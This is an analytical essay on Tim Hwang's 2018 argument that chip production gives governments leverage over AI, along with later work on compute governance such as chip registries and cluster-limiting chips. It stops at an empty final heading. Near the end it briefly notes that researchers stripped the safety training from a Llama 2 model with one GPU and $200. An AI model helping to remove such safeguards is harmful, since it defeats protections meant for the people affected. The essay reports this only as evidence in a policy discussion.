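# Tim Hwang's 2018 argument that computer hardware gives governments leverage over AI

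## Chips and AI policy up to March 2018

*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* is a paper by Tim Hwang about the computer chips behind AI and how governments might use them to steer it. Hwang put it online in March 2018, signing as a research affiliate of the MIT Media Lab, and also posted it on SSRN, a repository for social-science papers. (He is not the Timothy Hwang who founded the policy-data company FiscalNote.) He argues that the design of chips and where they are made affect how fast AI advances, what it can do, and who controls it. He also argues that governments can monitor and regulate hardware more easily than software or data, because a small number of companies make these chips in large, fixed plants.

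People in the field now often use "compute" to mean the computing power that trains or runs AI systems, and by extension the chips that supply it. What these chips do and where they come from help explain why someone would look to them for political leverage.

### Training, inference and four kinds of chip

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program improves by working through examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its dominant technique is the neural network, which is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the computation that produces a model from data. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Inference is the computation that runs the model afterwards, as when a phone picks out a face in a photograph.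 Training and inference place different demands on hardware. Hwang notes that energy use may hardly matter while a data center trains a vision system, but it can matter a great deal once the system runs on a phone's battery. A delay that matters little in training can be serious in a vehicle that must correct its course at speed.

Both training and inference consist largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If x is the list of n numbers entering one layer of a network, and W is that layer's table of weights, then the layer computes for each output i the sum

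y_i = W_i1·x_1 + W_i2·x_2 + … + W_in·x_n

and applies a simple function to the result. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, and no output has to wait for any other, so the work splits easily among many processors. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, has a few powerful cores and handles a few tasks at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has a great many weaker cores that work in parallel. Engineers devised that arrangement for drawing images, and it happened to suit neural networks as well.

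Researchers laid the foundations of machine learning in the 1950s, but for decades neural networks lacked the processing power to do much. According to figures Hwang cites, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 37 million in 2000 to 2.3 billion in 2009. GPUs and a public library of 14 million labeled images then helped neural networks overtake older methods of computer vision. This shift is usually dated to a 2012 image-recognition contest, in which AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, got its error rate below 25 percent. No entrant had done so in the two previous years.

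Two other kinds of chip are less flexible than CPUs and GPUs but can run inference faster and on less energy. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) consists of standard logic blocks that the buyer can connect and reconnect after manufacture. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has a fixed design for one kind of task. Both cost more than CPUs and GPUs, and an ASIC takes so much time and money to develop that it is economical only in large quantities. By the time of the paper, Microsoft was using FPGAs in its data centers and Google had its own ASIC, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Training was harder on these chips because they tended to calculate less precisely and exchange data with external memory too slowly, though the newest TPU could handle both training and inference.

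In 2018 it was hard to say how much faster specialized chips were. Google claimed that its TPU ran inference fifteen to thirty times as fast as contemporary GPUs and CPUs. Nvidia, the leading GPU company, objected that the comparison left out its latest generation of chips. The industry had no common benchmark for machine-learning chips that could settle the dispute.

### Who designs chips and who makes them

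Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments both design and manufacture chips. Many of the leading AI hardware companies, including Nvidia, its rival AMD and the FPGA company Xilinx, are "fabless". They design chips and pay other companies to make them, which spares them the expense of a fabrication plant, or "fab". Foundries, such as the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), make chips to other companies' designs. Hwang repeatedly and mistakenly calls companies like Nvidia "fabless foundries". He means fabless companies, since a foundry owns a fab.

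Cost explains much of the division. Hwang puts the price of a single advanced plant at up to $20 billion, and Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2023) gives the same figure, including the cost of developing the manufacturing process. Few firms can spend that much, and by 2016 TSMC had 59 percent of the foundry market. GlobalFoundries followed with 11 percent, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), also Taiwanese, with 9, and China's SMIC with 6. Chip design was also concentrated. In the third quarter of 2017, Nvidia had 72.8 percent of the GPU market and AMD had the rest. Manufacturing has remained concentrated. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, a small number of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips.

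### Hardware in earlier accounts of AI

Hwang criticizes earlier writers on AI policy for mentioning computing power without examining it further. His main example is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published in 2016. He points out that it mentions more powerful computers only in passing, as one of three causes of recent progress, alongside big data and better algorithms. A companion plan for federal research did make AI hardware a priority, but only because faster chips would advance the field. He finds much the same in reports from the Royal Society, a House of Commons committee and the World Economic Forum. These accounts treat hardware as a quantity that grew until there was enough for machine learning to advance rapidly.

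The short version of the story leaves out everything else about a chip. Whether a chip can run on a battery affects where a camera can recognize faces. Whether its owner can alter it after sale affects how quickly anyone can repair a biased model. Which country's factories made it also matters to other countries. Hwang accepts that the short version let writers concentrate on harmful uses of AI, a reasonable focus, but he thinks it also hid some of the causes of those harms.

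This seems a fair description of the general policy reports Hwang names. But he goes on to show that governments had been treating chips as strategic goods for decades. A few writers outside that mainstream had also already connected chip factories with the control of AI.

### Governments and chips before AI

The United States had long regarded semiconductors as a matter of national security because weapons and consumer electronics both depend on them. In the interventions that Hwang recounts, officials acted out of concern about military computing, secure supply and foreign competition, not AI.

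Export controls, which require government permission to send listed goods or technology abroad, already covered high-performance computers. The Commerce Department sorted countries into tiers, and sales to particular countries or users required prior government review if processor performance exceeded certain thresholds. Officials could block a sale on national security or anti-terrorism grounds. In 2015, three years before the paper, the Obama administration used chips to limit a rival's computing power when it targeted the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 by restricting sales of advanced microprocessors to several research sites connected with it.

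The US government also restricted foreign ownership of chip companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews deals that could give foreigners control of American businesses. In 2017 President Trump blocked a Chinese state-run fund from buying Lattice Semiconductor, an FPGA company. Hwang attributes the block to CFIUS, but the Treasury statement in his footnote is about "the President's Decision". The Treasury cited the integrity of the semiconductor supply chain and the government's use of Lattice products. According to figures in Hwang's paper, Lattice had only 3 percent of FPGA sales, which suggests that the government had become willing to intervene even over small chip companies.

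The Obama administration also stopped a Chinese fund from acquiring the American assets of Aixtron, a German company, in 2016. In early 2018 the Trump administration blocked a $580 million Chinese offer for Xcerra, a Massachusetts semiconductor company. In March, the month the paper appeared, it blocked a $117 billion bid for Qualcomm by Broadcom, which was then based in Singapore. Most of these cases stemmed from a 2014 Chinese plan to lead the whole semiconductor supply chain by 2030, backed by $100 billion to $150 billion of public and private money.

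The US government had already subsidized chipmaking in the 1980s. As Japanese chipmakers gained ground, it joined American semiconductor firms in setting up SEMATECH, a consortium for research into manufacturing. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) contributed $870 million over the following years, which the companies matched. In 1996, with the American share of the market growing again, SEMATECH's directors voted to stop taking federal money. How much of the recovery the consortium caused is disputed, though Hwang thinks the consensus is favorable.

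A later program went less well. From 2004 the Defense Department and the National Security Agency arranged long-term contracts for chips they could trust, but they relied on IBM, the only American company able to supply the most advanced ones. IBM was losing money on its foundries, and in a deal announced in 2014 it paid GlobalFoundries, which belonged to the emirate of Abu Dhabi, $1.5 billion to take them. The government approved the transfer and signed a supply contract with the new owner, and in 2015 its auditors could find no near-term alternative. In this case, concentrated production left the government with very little leverage.

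### Earlier proposals to control AI through chips

The idea of holding back AI by controlling chip factories was at least six years old when Hwang wrote. Its most detailed earlier statement is Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012, later revised). Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every few years. Branwen was concerned about whole brain emulation, the hypothetical copying of a human brain into software, which some people regard as a threat to humanity's survival. The essay argues that emulation would need enormous computing power, and therefore the continuation of Moore's law, which depends on ever more advanced factories. Because those factories are few, expensive and within the reach of states, regulating them globally could delay emulation.

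Much of Branwen's essay presents evidence that chip factories are few and fragile. Twenty manufacturers could produce chips at the old 130-nanometer scale, but only five could at the 20 to 22 nanometers that was new in 2012. A plant that cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 cost about $5 billion by 2010. In December 2010, a power interruption of less than a tenth of a second at a single Toshiba plant cut the world's output of flash memory for the quarter by 7.5 percent, by one analyst's estimate. Branwen argues that moving chipmaking to smaller plants would not defeat regulation, because the lost economies of scale would make chips more expensive and slow progress, which is the regulator's goal. Branwen adds that a competitive plant would be hard to hide because of its size and its use of water and electricity.

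Branwen wrote about whether this was feasible and expressly declined to argue that anyone should do it. One obstacle was that the leading factories might be in China by the 2040s, and Branwen thought it very unlikely that a Chinese government committed to economic growth and suspicious of international agreements would join such a scheme.

In a footnote, Branwen quotes a blunter proposal that Anthony Berglas made between 2009 and 2012: "Just make it illegal to build the chips." Berglas's reasoning is close to the contrast between hardware and software that is central to Hwang's paper. He argued that a small team of programmers anywhere might write an intelligent program, but nobody can build an advanced chip in a garage. He compared chips with nuclear fuel, which is much harder to make than the bomb that uses it. Berglas later stopped believing that anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

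One month before Hwang's paper, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report on the criminal, military and political misuse of AI, raised the idea of monitoring computing hardware. Its appendix of open questions notes that inspectors already monitor fissile material and chemical plants, and names hardware as an obvious input to AI that might be monitored in the same way. The report suggests that a public or semi-public database could record where the world's computing power is, and that this would be even more valuable if governments later wanted enforceable limits on the use of hardware. It does not recommend such monitoring, but asks whether it is feasible, whether video game consoles should count, and whether tracking computing power would encourage a wasteful race to have the most. It also discusses AI chips with built-in security, such as a chip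 that would not let anyone copy a trained model off it without first deleting the original.

In their report, Brundage, Avin and colleagues apply the argument from concentration to drones. The manufacturer DJI had about 70 percent of the consumer drone market, and they judge that this makes drone hardware easier to govern than AI software. Their passage on monitoring computers does not apply the argument to chipmakers and deals only with where computing power is.

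Hwang knew this work. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and its list of participants includes "Tim Hwang, Google". Hwang cites the report once, for its account of misuse, and mentions neither Branwen nor Berglas in his 177 footnotes. His paper was early, but not the first to identify chip production as a place to control AI. Branwen had asked whether states could delay a technology that did not exist yet, while Hwang wrote about machine learning that companies were already selling and policy instruments that the Commerce Department and CFIUS were already using.

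## What the paper argued in March 2018

Most of Hwang's paper is about how hardware affects AI, and only the last few pages are about what governments could do with hardware. He first argues that specialized chips will spread the use of AI while its production stays in a few data centers, that computing power is beginning to replace data, and that countries will compete over chips because they can control little else in AI. His policy conclusion depends mainly on the last of these arguments.

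### Inference on devices, training in data centers

Hwang started with the speed and low energy use of specialized chips, because delay and energy use determine where inference can happen. If running a model would drain a device's battery, the device has to send its data to a data center and wait for the answer. That rules out places with poor connections and tasks that need an immediate answer. Hwang expected FPGAs and ASICs to ease these limits, especially in products that sell enough units to pay for a custom chip. Even Nvidia, which championed the GPU, had put a specialized unit into its computer for self-driving cars and published the design for others to manufacture.

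Training needed a great deal of computation, and most researchers still did it on GPUs because specialized chips were not yet good at it. Hwang therefore expected that the few organizations with the money to own or rent enough computers would keep making the most sophisticated models in central facilities. Once trained, the models could run almost anywhere.

Hwang called small, efficient chips that run AI on the device itself a mixed blessing for privacy. A camera with such a chip can recognize faces even where the connection is poor, so surveillance becomes possible in more places. People who misuse a model on their own hardware also avoid a cloud company that might notice and stop them. But a phone that can sort its owner's photographs by face doesn't have to send them to a company's servers. If these chips became cheap enough, advocates and policymakers could argue that more private designs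 were practical.

Hwang also worried about how flawed models would be repaired. Researchers were finding that machine-learning systems often gave biased results and that attackers could manipulate them. A company that runs its model in the cloud can correct it once for every user, but fixing a model wired into a chip inside a product may require a new chip. He concluded that companies would come under pressure to test models more thoroughly before release, instead of fixing them later, and that regulators might place more duties on those who create models.

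This argument is weaker than it looks, because a specialized chip need not contain a fixed model. An ASIC can have fixed circuits for multiplying matrices and still load a model's weights from memory. Google was already letting outside researchers use its TPU for their own work, and the buyer of an FPGA can reconfigure its circuits. Repairing a model on chips like these depends on whether the manufacturer can send an update to the device. Hwang's warning applies fully only to models built permanently into the circuitry, or to products that nobody can update after they leave the factory.

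Hwang named two lines of research that could change where training happens as well. In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and share only the resulting updates to a common model. One-shot learning aims to train a model from very few examples. Either could move training out of the data center, which would weaken any policy that relied on its staying there.

### Computing power in place of data

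Machine learning needs both data and computation, and data was often harder to get. Privacy and copyright law can make it unavailable, and collecting it in the physical world is slow and expensive. Hwang thought that simulation learning, self-play and meta-learning were reducing the dependence on data.

In simulation learning, a program practices in a virtual environment. A real robot arm learning to grasp things needs objects, storage space, electricity and maintenance, while a simulated arm can make as many attempts as the computer has time for. Engineers then use what the program has learned to control a real arm. The method fails if the simulation is unrealistic. Hwang thought it would suit robots better than group behavior or ecosystems, because nobody understands those well enough to simulate them.

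In self-play, a program produces its own training examples by competing against itself. Hwang cites AlphaZero, a system from Google's DeepMind laboratory that reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without the records of human games that earlier versions had needed. More computing power lets a program play more games, and soon more than people have ever recorded. But self-play helps only where a contest between two programs generates the experience the task requires.

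Meta-learning automates the design of neural networks. Engineers usually arrange a network's layers and connections by hand, but in meta-learning a program tries out designs and learns which ones work. Some of these designs had already beaten human ones on standard tests. Meta-learning replaces data less directly than simulation does, but it can get more out of the same examples and do some of the work of scarce specialists. It also requires more computation, because the search for a design is itself a training process.

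Hwang used these techniques to criticize forecasts of how many jobs AI would replace. Economists often asked experts whether machines could perform a broad skill, such as handling irregular objects. He objected that the answer depends on the data available for each setting. Teaching a machine to grasp an object in a bright room takes different data from teaching it to do so underwater or in the dark. The main obstacle to automation may be the price of computing where simulation or self-play works, but elsewhere it is still the cost of data, which can be prohibitive. He therefore expected automation to advance unevenly, and faster in robotics, financial markets, online advertising and military drones. He added that employers may be slow to adopt a machine that can do the job, and that local history and culture affect whether they adopt it.

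Hwang expected the same techniques to favor companies that already had a lot of computing power, such as Google and Facebook. A firm with years of records on farm machinery has an advantage in training agricultural robots, but a technology company with enough computing power might simulate the machinery and enter the market without those records, or at least bargain harder over a partnership. Meta-learning could in theory help firms that lack AI specialists, but it still took specialists to use it, so Hwang thought it would mostly strengthen companies that employed them. He foresaw an industry in which a few technology companies supplied AI as a service to everyone else.

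This account is in some tension with Hwang's statement that computing power was becoming a commodity that companies could rent. A newcomer with money but no data should then benefit from simulation too. The large companies keep their advantage only if competitive systems need more computation than a newcomer can afford to rent, and Hwang gives no costs to show whether they do. His better evidence is that Google and Amazon were already selling machine learning as a service, so they could profit even from firms that competed with them.

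### Why countries would compete over chips

Hwang's geopolitical argument starts from the premise that a state's policy depends on what it can control. AI researchers publish openly, anyone can download the standard software toolkits, and more people learn to use them every year, so a government would struggle to keep any of this from a rival. Chips, by contrast, come from a few companies with large plants in fixed locations. Hwang concluded that international rivalry over AI would largely be rivalry over the chip supply chain.

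Hwang had the United States and China in mind. American firms accounted for half of the world's semiconductor sales in 2016, but about three quarters of advanced manufacturing capacity was in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and China in 2015. The American share of manufacturing capacity had fallen from 42 percent in 1980 to 16 percent by 2007. China consumed 57 percent of the world's semiconductors in 2014 but had only about 6 percent of the most advanced plants in 2015. The Chinese government's July 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 listed a lack of high-end chips among the country's weaknesses. China's industry ministry then set performance targets for Chinese AI chips to reach by 2020.

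This made Taiwan important to both countries. TSMC made much of Nvidia's high-performance GPU output, and Xilinx relied on TSMC and UMC for its FPGAs. As the US government made it harder for Chinese investors to buy American chip companies, Hwang expected Taiwan's rules on trade and foreign investment to matter more. Chinese companies were already recruiting there. In 2017 they hired a former chief executive of UMC and two research leaders from TSMC, and TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, complained that Taiwan was losing talent and attracting none. Hwang did not predict whether the United States could deny China advanced chips or whether China could learn to make them. He discussed Taiwan only in terms of trade, investment and recruitment, and did not consider how a war or blockade would affect the chip supply.

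### How concentrated the market was

Hwang lists market shares but does not measure concentration. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which American antitrust agencies use when they review mergers. It is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five firms of equal size score 2,000. The following calculations are not in the paper, but they use the shares it gives for foundries and FPGA companies in 2016 and for GPU companies in the third quarter of 2017:

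- Foundries (TSMC, GlobalFoundries, UMC, SMIC): 59² + 11² + 9² + 6² = 3,719
- GPUs (Nvidia, AMD): 72.8² + 27.2² ≈ 6,040
- FPGAs (Xilinx, Intel's Altera, Microsemi, Lattice): 53² + 36² + 7² + 3² = 4,163

The foundry figure is a minimum because it leaves out the smaller companies that held the remaining 15 percent. None was larger than SMIC, so they could have added at most about 80 points. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies introduced that cutoff in 1982, raised it in 2010 and returned to it in their 2023 guidelines, which still shape their reviews, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*. When Hwang wrote, the agencies presumed a merger illegal only if the market would score above 2,500 afterwards (Congressional Research Service, 2024). All three markets were well above both cutoffs.

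The market shares are less suited to the argument than Hwang implies. He describes the foundry shares as shares of the global market for fabrication, but they come from IC Insights' *Pure-Play Foundry Market Surges 11% in 2016 to Reach $50B* (2017), which covers only companies that specialize in making other firms' chips and so omits Intel's and Samsung's large plants. The GPU shares are for separate graphics cards, as TechRadar's *Vega’s performance disappoints as AMD loses ground to Nvidia in GPU market* makes clear. Dow's *Add-in board market increased in Q3’17 from last quarter* attributes much of the demand for those cards to gamers and cryptocurrency miners, so the figures do not show who supplied chips for AI.

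A merger cutoff is also of little use for judging political power, since antitrust officials use it to assess whether a few firms could harm competition. A government that wants leverage has to know where the firms are and whose laws bind them. The most relevant figure for that purpose is the 68 percent combined share of the foundry market held by TSMC and UMC, both based in Taiwan.

### Hardware as a point of control

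In the conclusion, Hwang argues that, compared with the software and data that AI also needs, hardware is produced more centrally, is easier for governments to monitor, and is harder to hide from regulation. Technology companies and professional bodies were then writing ethical principles for AI. Hwang thought these principles would become harder to enforce as more people became able to use the technology, and that policy on computing power would usefully supplement them.

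Hwang mentions three kinds of tool that governments can use. Trade policy and export controls can affect who gets chips. Industrial policy can build up a domestic chip industry, as SEMATECH tried to do, or secure a supply of computing power for companies and government agencies. Regulations and industry standards can favor particular ways of building AI products. He does not work out an example, but a rule requiring cameras to process faces on the device would fit his earlier discussion of privacy. Unlike export controls, which limit a rival's access to chips, such a standard would protect consumers, and it would not require the government to control any factory.

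Hwang supports his claim about centralization with many figures but barely defends the other two. A government can plausibly find and watch a factory that costs billions of dollars, but finished chips are harder to monitor because their owners can ship, resell or rent them. Monitoring would be harder still if, as Hwang forecast, AI chips ended up in large numbers of consumer devices.

Hwang warned that the leverage might not last. Training could come to require less computation through one-shot learning or through transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned in one field to another. He also noted that the leverage could undermine itself, because a country or company that fears losing access to chips has a reason to invest in methods that need fewer of them. He thought effective AI would probably continue to need a lot of computing power, but he wanted any policy to allow for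 the possibility that it would not. This is a problem for the tools he preferred, since restricting chips more aggressively strengthens the incentive to do without them. Hwang does not discuss how a government should weigh a restriction's immediate effect against this later drawback.

### Who holds the leverage, and over what

Concentration alone does not give any particular government control. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) studies the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. It argues that a state can exploit a central point in an economic network only if it has physical or legal authority over that point and domestic institutions capable of using it. If several states share authority over the central points, they may have to cooperate.

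By this standard, the American position in 2018 was mixed. Nvidia, AMD and Xilinx were American companies, so the US government could regulate what they sold. But Nvidia relied on TSMC's foundry in Taiwan, so the United States would have needed Taiwan's cooperation or some legal hold over TSMC to control manufacturing as well. Hwang describes this split between American design and Asian manufacturing in detail, but his conclusion refers only to "those seeking to find levers," as if they were all equally well placed. Concentration that gives one government leverage also makes others dependent, as the Pentagon had discovered when IBM gave up its foundries.

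Control over training also gives only partial control over use. Once a developer releases a trained model, others can copy it and run it on hardware that might be inadequate for training. This problem follows directly from Hwang's account of inference moving onto devices, though he does not mention it when he recommends hardware as a point of control. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), regulation has so far focused on training, even though models can now become more capable by using extra computation during inference, for example to attempt a problem repeatedly or reason for longer.

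Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that a rapid shift toward computation at the time of use would derail rules based on the amount of computation used in training. He also expects it to make models with freely available weights less important. A model that needs a lot of hardware for every answer is of limited use to someone who has the weights but few chips. Controlling the chip supply could therefore remain effective for such models even where rules about training fail, though it would do little about a model that runs on a phone.

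### What the paper left out

Hwang hardly mentions the machines that foundries use to make chips. He traces the supply chain from design through manufacturing to testing and packaging, but never asks who equips the factories. He quotes a remark that many Chinese plants relied on used equipment but does not pursue it. He describes Aixtron, a German company that makes such machines, as a "semiconductor manufacturer." As a result, he overlooks that a government might influence factories outside its territory by controlling the equipment they need.

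Hwang does not propose a training-compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a developer has legal duties. The only thresholds in the paper are existing export limits on computer performance. He also does not suggest a way to track chips after they are sold, although Brundage, Avin and colleagues had raised the idea of a database of computing resources a month earlier, in a report he cites.

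Hwang was concerned with surveillance, bias, criminal misuse, unemployment, corporate power and rivalry between states. He did not discuss catastrophic risk either, such as AI that escapes human control or threatens human survival, the kind of danger that had led Branwen to think about chip factories. Readers can therefore accept his case for governing hardware without accepting any forecast about superhuman machines. But he did not say how strict controls would have to be to stop even one dangerous model from being trained anywhere, which is much harder than slowing a rival or improving a consumer product.

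## How later research took up the argument

Hwang argued that computing power was becoming more important to AI, but he did not measure how much of it the leading systems used. *AI and compute* (2018), published by the AI company OpenAI two months after his paper, reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. At the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

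### Measuring the growth of training compute

The analysis behind these figures, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, used two methods. Where a paper described its network in enough detail, the researchers counted the operations:

operations = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data

The factor of 2 counts each multiplication and addition separately, and the factor of 3 covers both running an example through the network and working backward to adjust the weights. For AlexNet, with 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, 1.2 million images and 90 passes, this comes to nearly 5 × 10^17 operations, or about 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day.) Where details were missing, the researchers multiplied the number of GPUs by their top speed, the training time and the fraction of that speed they assumed was used,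 typically a third. AlexNet ran on two GPUs for five or six days, so this method gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the 300,000-fold growth.

These figures describe well-known systems that used a lot of computation for their time. Important work could still require little computation. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed only 0.089 petaflop/s-days. But the results that required a lot of computation support Hwang's view that computing power was starting to replace data and specialists. AlphaGo Zero, at the top of the chart, learned by self-play. An experiment in automated network design, which Hwang called meta-learning, trained 12,800 networks and used at least 4,000 times as much computation as AlexNet.

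Researchers have since revised OpenAI's estimate of how fast training compute was growing. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes a version with a doubling time of 3.5 months, only slightly different from the original post. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites a larger correction, based on more data, from the research group Epoch AI, which put the doubling time at 5.6 months between 2010 and March 2023. At that rate, compute grows about 4.4 times a year, compared with more than 11 times under OpenAI's figure. Even the slower rate far exceeds the growth in GPU computing power per dollar, which doubled every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, and so became more dependent on the companies that supply them.

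In an addendum, OpenAI advised policymakers to consider more funding for academic AI research, since some of that research was becoming expensive. It did not conclude, as Hwang had, that hardware gives governments leverage over AI.

### Hwang's second proposal

Hwang returned to competition between states in *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition* (Hwang, 2020), a June 2020 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He examined how democracies can keep up with authoritarian states in machine learning. He thought authoritarian governments could gather data more easily and impose new systems without public consent, and that they had a stronger motive to invest because the technology helps them watch and control people. He proposed that democracies fund research to make machine learning need less data, earn public trust more easily and work less well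 for surveillance.

To reduce the need for data, Hwang recommended funding few-shot learning (training from a handful of examples), simulation and self-play. AlphaZero had already used self-play to learn without the 30 million human moves that its predecessor AlphaGo started from. Hwang doubted that companies such as Google and Facebook would invest enough in these methods, because they already had enormous datasets. Even if the research succeeded, he expected only "narrow parity", because simulation still suited only some tasks. For example, a drone trained in a simulation without wind may fly badly outdoors.

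He also acknowledged that simulation and self-play need more computing power, so democracies would have to give researchers affordable access to commercial clouds and build their own secure computing facilities. In 2018 he had written about chips as something a government could restrict or regulate, whereas in 2020 he treated computing power as a supply that democracies had to secure. He did not cite the earlier paper in his 2020 endnotes.

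By 2020, some of Hwang's judgments had also changed. In 2018 he had warned that learning from few examples could make computing power less important, and had described federated learning as a way to move training out of the data center. He now wanted governments to fund both. He had also expected simulation and self-play to strengthen the largest technology companies, but now suggested that these techniques could lower barriers to entry.

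Hwang's 2018 argument about hardware bears on his 2020 argument about data, though he did not connect them in the 2020 report. If simulation and self-play make data less important, authoritarian states lose an advantage, but access to chips matters more. That would benefit the country with more control over the supply chain he described in 2018. The 2020 report therefore leaves open whether his strategy would help democracies or whoever had the most chips.

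### Whether computing power concentrates AI research

Hwang had predicted that the need for computing power would favor a few large companies. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) tested a related claim about research. They collected 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 leading computer science conferences, ten of them in AI. They treated AlexNet's 2012 victory as an unexpected shock and asked who published more or less at AI conferences as a result.

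They used the other 47 conferences to estimate what would have happened without deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. They combined these conferences statistically into an artificial comparison that had followed the same course as the AI conferences before 2012. The gap that opened afterward is the estimated effect of deep learning. They counted a paper for a group if at least one of its authors belonged to that group.

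| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

For the lowest group, the loss is about a quarter of its average output. Firms also worked mainly with the top universities: their joint papers with the top 50 rose by 26 per conference each year, compared with 4 for those ranked 301 to 500. Ahmed and Wahed found no such effect when they repeated the test on software engineering conferences or set the date of the shock to 2009. With a different university ranking, the loss remained statistically significant for universities ranked 201 to 300, but not for those ranked 301 to 500.

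The study is good evidence that deep learning changed who publishes, but weaker evidence that computing power was the reason. Deep learning also made large datasets and specialists more valuable, and the same companies had plenty of both. An analysis of the words in the papers showed that large firms published more on deep learning than universities did, but the two researchers attribute the divide to computing power only "in part". They do show how high the costs had become. By one estimate, training AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million, while Carnegie Mellon University's robotics laboratory, the largest in the world, had an annual budget of $90 million.

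Rebecca Gelles and colleagues at CSET reached a different result in a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024. Respondents worried more about finding talent and data for their projects than about computing power, and academics and industry researchers differed little on this. Those who already used a great deal of computing power were the exception, and wanted more.

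Both results could be true, because researchers may choose projects that suit their machines and so not feel short of computing power, even though they have given up competing at the most demanding conferences. The survey does weaken the case for simply handing out computing time. Sastry and colleagues likewise note that extra computing power helps only people with the skills to use it.

Hwang predicted concentration in the market for AI products, which neither study measures. The structure of the cloud business is more relevant. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate it outside China, and Sastry and colleagues observe that most major developers of large models either belong to one of the three or have a computing partnership with one. This is much like the industry Hwang foresaw, although it does not prove that computing power alone produced it.

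### The case for compute governance in 2024

In February 2024, Sastry and eighteen colleagues published a detailed case for compute governance, the use of chips and computing power to make or enforce AI policy. They came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Cambridge and other institutions. Their paper names four properties that make hardware governable, a topic Hwang had covered in one sentence.

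| Hwang | Sastry and colleagues | Reasoning in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| More centralized | Concentrated supply chain | TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build |
| Easier to monitor | Detectability | Large-scale training takes thousands of chips in data centers that use a lot of power |
| Less able to evade governance | Excludability | Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it |
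| No equivalent | Quantifiability | Officials can count chips and measure their performance |

The first row covers the machines that foundries depend on, which Hwang had left out. The second gives an argument for something he had only asserted. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, so it is hard to hide. But an inspector who finds a data center cannot tell what its computers are doing unless the owner keeps and shares records.

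Hwang's third property matches excludability only loosely, since he was writing about escaping rules and the later researchers are writing about denying access. Like Hwang, they contrast chips with data and algorithms, and they cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. They also add quantifiability, which matters because a legal rule can then specify an amount of compute. OpenAI had already called compute "unusually quantifiable" in 2018.

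Sastry and colleagues also explain why a government would intervene before a model exists. They argue that if a model could help someone design a pathogen, rules on its use would come too late. Running one copy of a model takes so little hardware that officials could not find every copy, and thieves or foreign states might ignore the law. This argument depends on a fear of catastrophe that is absent from Hwang's paper.

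They describe three things governments could do with computing power, and illustrate each with several policies. The authors disagree about which of these, if any, would be desirable.

Visibility means knowing who is building and running advanced AI. An international registry could require chipmakers, sellers and resellers to report every transfer of an advanced AI chip, and each chip could carry a unique identifier. Auditors could then look for missing chips. Smugglers could not easily make unregistered chips, because advanced chip factories are hard to build.

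Allocation means influencing who gets computing power and for what. In one proposal, a government or group of governments would set up a reserve to buy most of the newest AI chips at market prices and then resell or rent them, much as a central bank manages the supply of money. If AI seemed to be advancing too fast, the reserve might deliver half of each order and hold the rest for at least six months. The scheme would raise prices, tie up a lot of public money in chips that lose value, and give the reserve's managers power over a whole field of technology.

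Enforcement means stopping rule violations. Since large models train on thousands of connected chips, manufacturers could build chips that communicate at full speed only within a small approved group. Buyers could still use these chips for modest work but could not efficiently combine them into a giant cluster. Unlike a ban on sales, this would target a particular use. Sastry and colleagues call such controls "highly speculative" because nobody has shown that they would withstand tampering.

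Some later researchers share Hwang's worry that the leverage might not last, because better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of reaching any given level of ability each year. They answer that the most capable models will still need the most computing power, so governments can monitor the few companies that build them. That works if the main danger comes from the newest models, but it does little about older models that become cheap enough for anyone to train, or about small specialized ones. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than a hundredth of the computation used for GPT-4. Researchers also removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models with one GPU and $200.

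### Privacy and centralized power

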